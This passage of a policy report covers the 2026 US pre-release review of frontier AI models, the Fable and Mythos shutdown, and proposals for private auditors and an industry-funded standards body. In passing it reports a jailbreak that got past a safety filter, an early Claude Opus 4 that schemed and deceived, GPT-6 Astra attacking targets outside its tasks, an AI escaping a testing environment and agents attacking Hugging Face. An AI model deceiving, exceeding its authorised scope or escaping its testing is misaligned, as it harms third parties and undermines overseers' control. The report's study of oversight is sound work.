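The reports that the administration pushed CAISI aside are mostly right. In April the center's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days of starting. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House asked Burns to resign when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the first Trump administration and left after about three months. The head of CAISI's parent agency then took over as acting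 director.

In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, attributes this to unnamed sources. Some officials resented Cairncross for the instruction because they thought he was giving a new group the work CAISI already did. A month earlier the White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

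The claim that CAISI's staff had to stop work altogether has less support. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in late June that they had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the period and could not even talk to other agencies. But the Journal's sources said CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with the rest of the government. Anthropic also says CAISI researchers tested its old and new safeguards for Fable and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A stop-work order may have applied for part of the spring, but by June the testers were working, though they could not publish.

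That mattered in the dispute over Fable because CAISI was the only government body that both had access to the safeguards and regularly published. The public knows CAISI's opinion of the safeguards only because Anthropic passed it on.

By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the White House would soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

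### Whether safety experts gained power

In the first American arrangement that worked like licensing, a businessman in the Cabinet decided about Fable, the administration chose who could have GPT-5.6 first, and the order gave the formal role to the head of an intelligence agency. AI safety people did not become the arbiters of which models are allowed, as Ngo had predicted they would under safety regulation. CAISI, the most obvious place in government for a safety expert to work, no longer spoke publicly. Burns lost his post because he had worked at Anthropic, a company that recruits many safety experts.

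The outcome better fits Ngo's other forecast, that people far better at power struggles would compete for control over AI. Safety experts did not have even a few early years in charge before that happened.

The 2026 review only partly tests Ngo's claim, which was about the regulation that safety advocates were proposing. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have created judges and a scoring rubric, and SB 1047 reserved a board seat for an expert in AI safety. The review had no such provisions because it had no statute. It shows that officials can run something like a licensing system without giving safety experts much say, but it is poor evidence about an agency that safety organisations helped design.

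Experts did influence events, since Amazon's researchers supplied the finding that led to the shutdown and Anthropic's staff built the classifier that helped to end it. But the researchers had shown only that a prompt could get past a filter. Lutnick decided whether that justified withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, which was a judgement about acceptable risk.

Leaving out the experts did not make the decisions easier to defend. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that Trump's officials had dismissed the risks and so had never hired the specialists they now needed. He told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the resulting system was "almost vibes-based". Ball, who worked for Trump, likewise wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience with frontier AI.

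### The administration's case

Trump argues in the order's opening section that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises security problems that several agencies have to handle together. He presents the review as consistent with his refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

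There is a good case for some review of this kind. A model that finds software flaws better than almost any human helps whoever has it first. A few weeks of early access would let software companies, banks and hospitals repair their systems before attackers know where to look. The order supports this with a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share the flaws they find and decide which to fix first. Some secrecy also makes sense, because publishing a hacking test in full would show foreign governments what American agencies can and cannot detect.

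The administration could also argue that it used a heavy power only briefly. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he said that his export bureau had evaluated the two models' "diversion risks", the danger that they would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On this account, officials saw a possible threat, stopped access while they checked, and restored it within three weeks. If they had waited for written proof, they might not have acted until after an attack.

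This argument supports a temporary stop better than it supports the one Lutnick ordered. The only customers for Mythos were organisations using it for defence. They lost access for at least two weeks, during which the shutdown took away the head start that the order was meant to give them. The government also has not explained why it thought a jailbreak of Fable made Mythos more dangerous, when the partners who had Mythos did not need a jailbreak.

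### Rules that nobody could read

On 26 June, Ball set out his criticism in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) also carried. It opens with a disclaimer that nothing in it is an official or unofficial view of OpenAI, whose model the government was then holding back. When Trump signed the order, Ball had argued that its voluntary testing was really compulsory preapproval, and he thought events had proved him right.

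His main charge was that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He argued that officials had no safety standard that would make them comfortable with a public release of a model as capable as Mythos, so they would have to refuse every request. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis from July, confirms that the government had by then published no procedures, standards or definitions for the voluntary framework.

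The prediction that officials would always refuse soon proved wrong. Four days after the essay appeared, Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Fable. But he did not publish a standard, which supports Ball's underlying complaint. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and other developers can learn little about what would satisfy the government from a private settlement over one jailbreak.

Ball also worried about developers' revenue. Developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay noticeably reduces the return. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to most of the world, and sales to a hundred approved customers would not cover the cost. He also argued that developers learn how to make safeguards both strong and usable by watching large numbers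 of people use them, which they cannot do while the model is off the market. However, learning from real attacks is acceptable only if the early mistakes are small.

He most feared that a few powerful groups, including the government, would have the best AI while the public could not see how they used it. Howard had made a similar argument against licensing in 2023, when he expected the companies to have privileged access. In 2026 the government also chose which organisations outside the companies could have it.

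Ball agreed with the administration that catastrophic risks needed a response, and he did not oppose regulation. He proposed a system of private auditors in place of the review.

The Cato Institute dislikes licensing of any kind and considers the FDA's process deeply flawed, yet it concludes that informal licensing is worse than formal licensing. An agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds, follow a known procedure, give public reasons and allow an appeal, and Congress limits its power. Anthropic had none of these protections. Officials acted on evidence they did not publish, with a power that the industry had no reason to expect them to use, and the company had to negotiate its way out.

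Anthropic had not refused the supposedly voluntary tests, so Cato is wrong to conclude from this episode that companies that refuse them will probably face retaliation. Anthropic says it worked with the government in the weeks before release to attack Fable's safeguards, and Cato's account mentions this cooperation. The episode therefore shows that taking part did not protect a company, which is arguably worse for the scheme because it weakens the incentive to volunteer.

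An informal regime can lift controls quickly, an advantage that Cato does not mention. Lutnick could end the controls with a letter, whereas a licensing statute might have kept Fable off the market for months while officials completed every step. A developer might reasonably prefer 19 days of chaotic controls to a year of due process, but it would be less sure if it had poor relations with the White House or no lawyers in Washington.

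### Five questions from Michelle De Mooy

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, as they have long reviewed other technology with both civilian and military uses. She asks whether the review is a process or just a way for officials to keep their options open. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it.

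De Mooy would let the tests stay classified but publish the kinds of ability that make a model "covered" and therefore subject to review. A developer could then predict before training ends whether its model will need a review. Export law offers a precedent, since for decades the government published the encryption key length that brought a product under export controls while keeping its own code-breaking methods secret.

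She also points out that the order gives 30 days for a review without defining when they start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they end. De Mooy would allow the model's release by default when time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. This would put the burden on officials, whereas in a licensing system a developer that hears nothing must keep waiting.

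De Mooy considers the question of who gets early access, and by what criteria, the least examined part of the scheme. She put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for joining them. An approved bank can repair its systems, and an approved software company can build products with a model its competitors cannot buy. She calls this industrial policy without accountability. University researchers, small firms and charities have little standing to negotiate a place on the list.

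The fourth question is how a developer can challenge a decision. She asks for written reasons, a stated way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. Her last question is what the public will learn, and when. She would publish yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, with prompt notice of any restriction. If the reviewers failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would be told, and repeated failures could end the programme unless legislators renewed it. Collman's condition that any gain in power should come with limits would require much the same.

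De Mooy correctly notes that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models under the order, but this protects developers less than it seems to. Lutnick stopped Anthropic from selling Fable without taking possession of it, which gave the company a strong reason to offer officials whatever access they wanted. A month after the shutdown began, no developer could assume it was safe to refuse a review, even though refusing was legal.

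### Who brought it on

Ball reports that Marc Andreessen and others in the industry blamed the crackdown on the people who had warned about AI, a claim he rejects. For three years, he writes, people in AI policy had wanted the government to understand the risks early so that it would not overreact when they arrived. He thinks officials acted because of what the models could do, not because of anyone's rhetoric.

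Ball's side of this argument is stronger, though he overstates it. At the end of 2025, a draft executive order still described the risk of catastrophe from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". If warnings had been enough, the administration would have acted sooner. It acted after models appeared that could find and exploit software flaws, and it acted against Fable after a specific report from Amazon. The order also addresses hacking but not the loss of control that many safety researchers fear most.

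Even so, officials rely on others to tell them what a model can do. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. That description is a sales claim, but it is also a warning and evidence, and officials who believed it had reason to worry about any gap in the safeguards. Years of argument about dangerous AI may also have made recalling a model seem a natural response. But the warnings cannot explain why officials had no standard, no appeals process and few specialists when they acted, since many of the people who gave the warnings had asked for all three.

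Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Several heads of AI companies later proposed their own plans for a standards body or a federal agency.

### The framework in December 2026

The administration finished the framework in August, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but kept it secret. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read it while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Small developers who had not seen the rules could not comply with them or find out whether they applied.

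The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing their models with other governments. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it answered any of De Mooy's questions. By early December there was still no sign that the White House had released it.

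The administration was meanwhile pursuing a separate voluntary accord, which six technology companies had signed in September. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord covers how companies supervise their own models and does not change the pre-release review.

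Congress may yet replace the arrangement. Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Until a statute sets out the requirements, a developer with a new frontier model has to guess what the government wants. Anthropic also knows that Lutnick has reserved the right to put Fable and Mythos back under licence.

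## Private auditors approved by the state

Dean Ball wanted private auditors to replace the federal review of June 2026. In the design he favours, the government decides which private organisations are competent and independent enough to audit developers, instead of approving models itself. California and Illinois enacted parts of this design in 2026, and a bill in Congress would apply it to the whole country. None of these measures lets an auditor forbid a release. The first drafts of California's law came closest, because they would have let private bodies grant and withdraw certificates for individual models.

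### What a certificate is worth

Ball set out his version in the 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and supervise private bodies, and developers could choose to seek certification from them. A certified developer would gain a safe harbour from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar design, in which the private bodies are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). It wants one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and several licensed IVOs that compete to find better ways of checking whether developers meet it. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets divide the work in much the same way.

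Supporters prefer private auditors to an agency mainly because AI changes so fast. Ball warned on Hyperdimensional that a safety standard written in late June 2026 might be irrelevant by September. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains a federal draft she co-wrote and calls private auditors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". "Inherently" seems too strong, since the UK AI Security Institute is a government body and tests new models before release. Speed depends a good deal on being able to hire the right people, and Trahan's draft would also let the federal testing office, CAISI, pay technical experts more than the normal government scale allows.

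An auditor's power depends on what a developer gains from its certificate. Besides providing legal protection, the certificate could be a condition for bidding on government contracts or getting insurance. Suppose that Halyard, the invented developer from the start of this report, expects to earn $500 million from a new model, and its auditor withdraws the certificate. If Halyard released the model anyway, it would lose $100 million in profit from public contracts and pay $150 million more for insurance. Its lawyers also expect $300 million in damages that the policy won't cover. Halyard would lose $50 million overall, so it shelves the model, even though no official has forbidden the release. If the lawyers had expected $200 million in damages, Halyard would have released the model and made $50 million.

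An auditor in the first position has something close to a veto, and Halyard may have fewer ways to challenge a refusal than if it came from an agency. Courts can review an agency's refusal under administrative law, but a private body's refusal may be only a matter of contract. Halyard's main protection is the option of going to another auditor, which is also the design's main weakness.

### How California's bill shrank

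Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a fairly ambitious version of the idea, but by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, it required nothing of developers. The California Senate Rules Committee's official analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's source. The table compares the bill with its companion AB 1405, the Illinois law SB 315, and two federal proposals by Trahan and Republican congressman Jay Obernolte.

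| Law or bill | Who approves the auditor | What the auditor checks | What it can do about a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 2025 drafts | California's attorney general | Whether a model or application meets the auditor's own requirements | Refuse or withdraw a certificate; the developer could release without one |
| SB 813, signed | California's Government Operations Agency | A model's risks, or a developer's compliance with state law, if the developer hires it | Report |
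| AB 1405, signed | The same agency keeps a register | The law mainly regulates the auditor's own conduct | Report to the company it audited |
| SB 315 (Illinois), signed | The developer hires an independent third party | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Report |
| Great American AI Act, draft | CAISI | Compliance with the framework, and whether the framework is adequate | Report to CAISI; refer violations to attorneys general |
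| FRONTIER Act, pending | An under secretary in the federal government | Much the same, for the largest developers | Report; only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model |

The bill changed between versions, according to the legislature's digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the 2025 drafts, a private body would have applied to the attorney general for a three-year approval, explaining how it meant to deal with hacking, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act or escape on their own. Once approved, it would have set its own requirements, subject to the attorney general's minimum rules, certified the models that met them, and decertified those that did not. If a safety organisation had won approval, it would have fitted Ngo's description of safety people as arbiters well, at least for developers that needed the certificate, because it would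 have both written the standard and judged models against it.

The certificate would have given developers less protection than Ball proposed. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary American negligence case, so the presumption would have changed less than it seems to. It would still have helped developers, because a jury may be reluctant to call a company careless when a state-approved expert has certified its model.

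By January 2026 a rewritten bill had replaced the attorney general with a new state commission and dropped the presumption. Later amendments removed the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, which would have housed SB 1047's board. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to release a model. In a lawsuit, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the law as voluntary and as the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. Being voluntary made it easier to pass unanimously, and the state Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to none.

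The remaining provisions set out a procedure for deciding who counts as a good auditor. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for IVOs and rules for suspending them. An auditor could lose its designation for a conflict of interest, a false statement, poor cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the safety experts are not guaranteed any particular number of seats. They may have more influence by applying to become IVOs, because each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

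Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before they sell or conduct the audits it covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. California will therefore be able to stop an auditor from doing these audits in the state, but it has given auditors no similar power over developers.

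### Compulsory audits in Illinois and in Congress

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from self-reporting to verification. The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

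The law firm Akerman explains that these auditors will check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. If a developer's framework promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before release, the auditor checks that the developer ran the test. This is useful because a published promise is worth little if nobody checks it. But a developer that promised only a weak test, and ran it, would pass. Auditors under this law would rarely need to judge how much risk the public should accept.

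Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its framework. It would also have to answer the harder question of whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe. Deciding what is acceptable is a value judgement, and the auditor would be the first to make it.

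The auditor still couldn't stop a release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* contrasts the draft with a system of government approval before deployment. The auditor would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the federal attorney general or the attorneys general of participating states, who could seek fines or injunctions. Because each framework has to cover the developer's decisions about release, a developer that broke its own rule against releasing a dangerous model might be taken to court. A judge would then decide the case, probably with the auditor's report as the main evidence. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, so at least some safety advocates did not see it as a gain in power.

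The sponsors turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes co-sponsor Erin Houchin on an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, describes two levels of checking. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to assess them at least every six months.

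After an assessment, the developer would have 14 days to respond, the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion, and the government would receive a report within 30 days. This timetable suits a review of how a company manages risk better than it suits a decision about a particular model, because a developer could release a model the day after an assessment and sell it for months before the next one.

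The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PRIA defines this as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days, with renewals. Secretary Howard Lutnick took similar action against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June without stating a basis or setting a time limit. The bill would give secretaries explicit power to do this, but would also specify how dangerous a model had to be before they could use it.

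Both proposals also depend on who licenses the auditors. Under the June draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the head of CAISI and could write the minimum quality standards. An administration that disliked an auditor's findings might use its licensing powers against the auditor. This risk is plausible, since the White House had forced out one CAISI director within days and told the center to stop publishing. Trahan's office says state attorneys general could ask to receive the audits and enforce the same rules, so that the federal government would not be a "single point of failure". This addresses only part of the risk, because the attorneys general could not license an auditor that the federal government had rejected.

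LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### What outside evaluators can do now

Outside evaluators have tested frontier models for years without any of these laws. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers. The UK AI Security Institute tests for dangers such as help with hacking. All three need the developer's agreement to examine a model before its release, and none has the legal power to keep it off the market.

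Evaluators may also need a developer's consent to publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. An evaluator could refuse such a condition, but it would then know less and the public would learn nothing from it.

Apollo came about as close to stopping a release as any evaluator has in public. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates, according to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2025. Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic continued training and released a later version after its own tests suggested that it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's specific, public advice was awkward to ignore, but Anthropic decided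 whether the fix was good enough.

The British institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates the same limit. Testers gave the model simulated hacking tasks with OpenAI's filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that it completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute reported this on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, and the public version had the filters. But the institute could not delay the release until outsiders had read its findings.

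Several models and training runs were halted in 2026, but no evaluator is publicly known to have made any of those decisions. The government held back Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face, but it published its findings on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the pause. METR may have had some influence in private, but OpenAI chose when to stop and when to start again.

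In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators can examine models that the company uses only internally, and can raise a problem before it has announced a release date. They also depend on the company for all their access to offices and documents. Whether they have any power will depend on their contracts, above all on whether they can warn the government or the public without permission and whether the company can remove them for doing so.

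The White House accord of 29 September adds an outside auditor at each of its six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise to the president but no law. After what happened to Fable, a company might well fear the president's displeasure more than a modest fine. Auditors could therefore have real influence, but only as long as the White House wanted companies to listen to them.

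### Too few auditors, who know each other too well

All of these plans need people who can judge a frontier model and don't work for its developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, concludes that California has to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. The FRONTIER Act evidently reflects the same worry, since it would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, monitor whether there are enough verifiers. The timing is also awkward, because Illinois audits begin on the day by which California must publish its criteria for a good auditor, and a year before California's register has to open.

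A legal duty to buy audits should attract people to the profession, and a start in 2028 gives them time to train. The shortage is also less severe for some audits. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised resembles work that accountants already do, and AB 1405 exempts state-licensed accounting firms from some of its rules because they answer to their own board. Large accounting firms could do much of the compliance work, which would give safety experts less power than either their critics or their supporters expect. But very few people can judge whether the promised tests were adequate, and many of them belong to the field that Ngo described.

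The Carnegie report's credits show how small that field is. Six of the 18 writers and advisers had changed jobs by the time it appeared. One had gone to Anthropic, another, Ball, to OpenAI, and two to Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The other two had joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another research institute. The report discloses all of this, and nobody did anything improper. Still, people who had worked together on how to verify AI companies were soon working for the companies, a major funder and the state.

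The FRONTIER Act seems to share the gap in earlier conflict rules, since PRIA's summary mentions independence only from the AI industry. The signed SB 813 does better because it requires an IVO to report annually to the agency and the legislature any change in its funding that bears on its independence. This covers foundation grants as well as developer fees. However, the law does not bar an organisation that lobbied for IVOs from becoming one, so the question Dan Hendrycks faced over Gray Swan could come up again.

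AB 1405's rules about changing jobs became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its digest, the signed version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, and from having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could sign a favourable report and start discussing a job with the same developer days later. A longer ban would have kept some capable people out of a profession that is already short of them, but it would still have been justified for whoever signs the report.

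### Who pays, and what happens to a lenient auditor

Guha and colleagues feared that auditors hired by the companies they check would become rubber stamps. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This stops a company from paying only for a good report, but it doesn't prevent the more common problem of an auditor going easy on a client because it wants to be hired again next year.

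One remedy has good evidence behind it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. A state could do the same for AI, funding the audits with a levy on developers. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because an auditor's opinion on whether an AI company manages risk well is less exact than a pollution reading.

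None of the measures in the table is known to assign auditors this way. They rely mainly on the threat of removal, which is also Fathom's answer to the worry that developers will shop around for the most lenient auditor. Removal works well when bad work shows up quickly, but catastrophes may be too rare to reveal it. Suppose a careless auditor passes a developer whose models have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰), so the government would most likely renew the auditor's licence. To catch such an auditor, it would have to look at smaller failures, such as incidents the auditor should have foreseen or faults that a second team finds in the same model.

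Lawsuits could in principle also discipline auditors, but both federal proposals would largely prevent them. The June draft makes an IVO immune from claims for losses caused by a model it audited. The FRONTIER Act, by PRIA's account, also grants immunity, except for death or serious injury that results from the IVO's wilful misconduct. Without immunity, a small non-profit could not risk auditing a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But immunity means that a careless auditor would risk only its licence, which strengthens the case for inspecting its work closely.

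### Whose standard the auditor applies

The Illinois law has auditors check a company against its own promises, which leaves the most important decision, what to promise, to the company. That is probably one reason the industry could accept it. The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had been urging lawmakers towards a "de facto" national standard based on such laws. Developers know their models best, and they have to publish their frameworks, so the public could see if a company promised almost nothing. But comparing that company with its rivals helps only if some of them promise more.

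The obvious correction is to have the auditor judge the framework too, as the June draft would. But someone has to decide what level of protection is acceptable, and if the statute doesn't, the auditors and the officials who license them will. A system designed to avoid licensing could therefore still make safety experts the arbiters, most easily if a certificate were worth as much as Halyard's. A legislature could limit their discretion by defining the acceptable level itself, for example by specifying how much a model may increase a novice's chance of breaking into a hospital's network. Legislators have avoided doing so, partly because the science is young and probably also because choosing any number would mean admitting that they accept some risk.

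## An industry-funded standards body or a federal agency

If legislators will not say how much risk is acceptable, whoever has the authority to act on test results will decide. In the summer of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies disagreed about who should have that authority. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a private body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Both would make testing compulsory for the most capable models, Amodei from the start and Hassabis after a voluntary period.

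Amodei published his essay on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Secretary forced Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos, so the shutdown cannot have prompted it. Hassabis published his on 14 July. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

### Where FINRA gets its power

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how the private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), works. Brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA and pay for it. It writes legally binding rules for these firms, inspects them and punishes breaches.

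FINRA, a private organisation, can make rules and punish firms only because the government supervises it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. American courts do not let a private body's rules take effect without government approval. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

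Congress has set up industry-funded standards bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas, who proposed one for AI in April 2026, thinks its main advantages over a federal agency are speed and pay. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much.

### What Hassabis copies and what he adds

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis copies the private status, federal oversight and industry funding. His standards body would write tests for hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and update them perhaps every three months. At first it would consult the companies about the tests, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

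Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would start by sharing models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. That second stage is licensing, and it is much closer to drug approval than to the work of FINRA, which mainly examines how firms behave.

The body would also have two powers that could matter more than a veto over one model. It would choose the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class", and so decide which developers it regulates. Thomas would let the government supervisor set that threshold, because established companies would want to set it to their own advantage. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", though Hassabis does not say who would decide this.

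He also leaves out most of the checks on FINRA. His essay names no supervising agency, no route of appeal and no method of choosing the board.

### Six experts on a board of eleven

In the essay, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios reports that the board would have an independent majority, and that he wants winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, to sit alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. That majority would not necessarily be made up of safety experts. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 award, disagree sharply about whether AI could threaten humanity.

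Suppose a board has eleven members, six of them independent experts. The experts want to keep a new model off the market, and the other five members want to release it. If everyone votes, the experts have the six votes needed for a simple majority but not the eight needed for a two-thirds majority.

| Voting rule | All six experts oppose release | One of the six supports release |
|---|---|---|
| Six votes to block a model | The experts block it alone | The other five experts must win over one more member |
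| Eight votes to block a model | They must win over two more members | They must win over three more members |
| Six votes to approve a model | The experts refuse it alone | They must win over one more member |
| Eight votes to approve a model | The experts refuse it alone | The other five experts still refuse it alone |

Under a simple majority, the six experts can win a vote without outside support only if they all agree, since a single dissenter would give the other side a six-to-five majority. FINRA's 12 public governors are in nearly the same position, because the vote would be tied if one of them sided with the 10 industry governors. With a lead of three seats, such as seven to four, the experts would still win if one of them dissented.

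Under a two-thirds rule, any four members of the board can defeat a motion, so the rule can work for or against the experts depending on what the board votes on. If models go on sale unless the board blocks them, the rule protects developers. If every model needs the board's approval, the experts could refuse one even if two of them dissented. Hassabis wants models to pass before release, which resembles the second arrangement. A legislator who added a two-thirds rule to restrain the experts could therefore end up giving four of them a veto.

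The board might never vote on individual models. In Thomas's version, technical staff would draft the rules, enforcement staff would test models, and the board would approve the rules and settle disputes. Employees unknown to the public would then have most of the discretion, much as they do at the FDA.

### Who picks the experts

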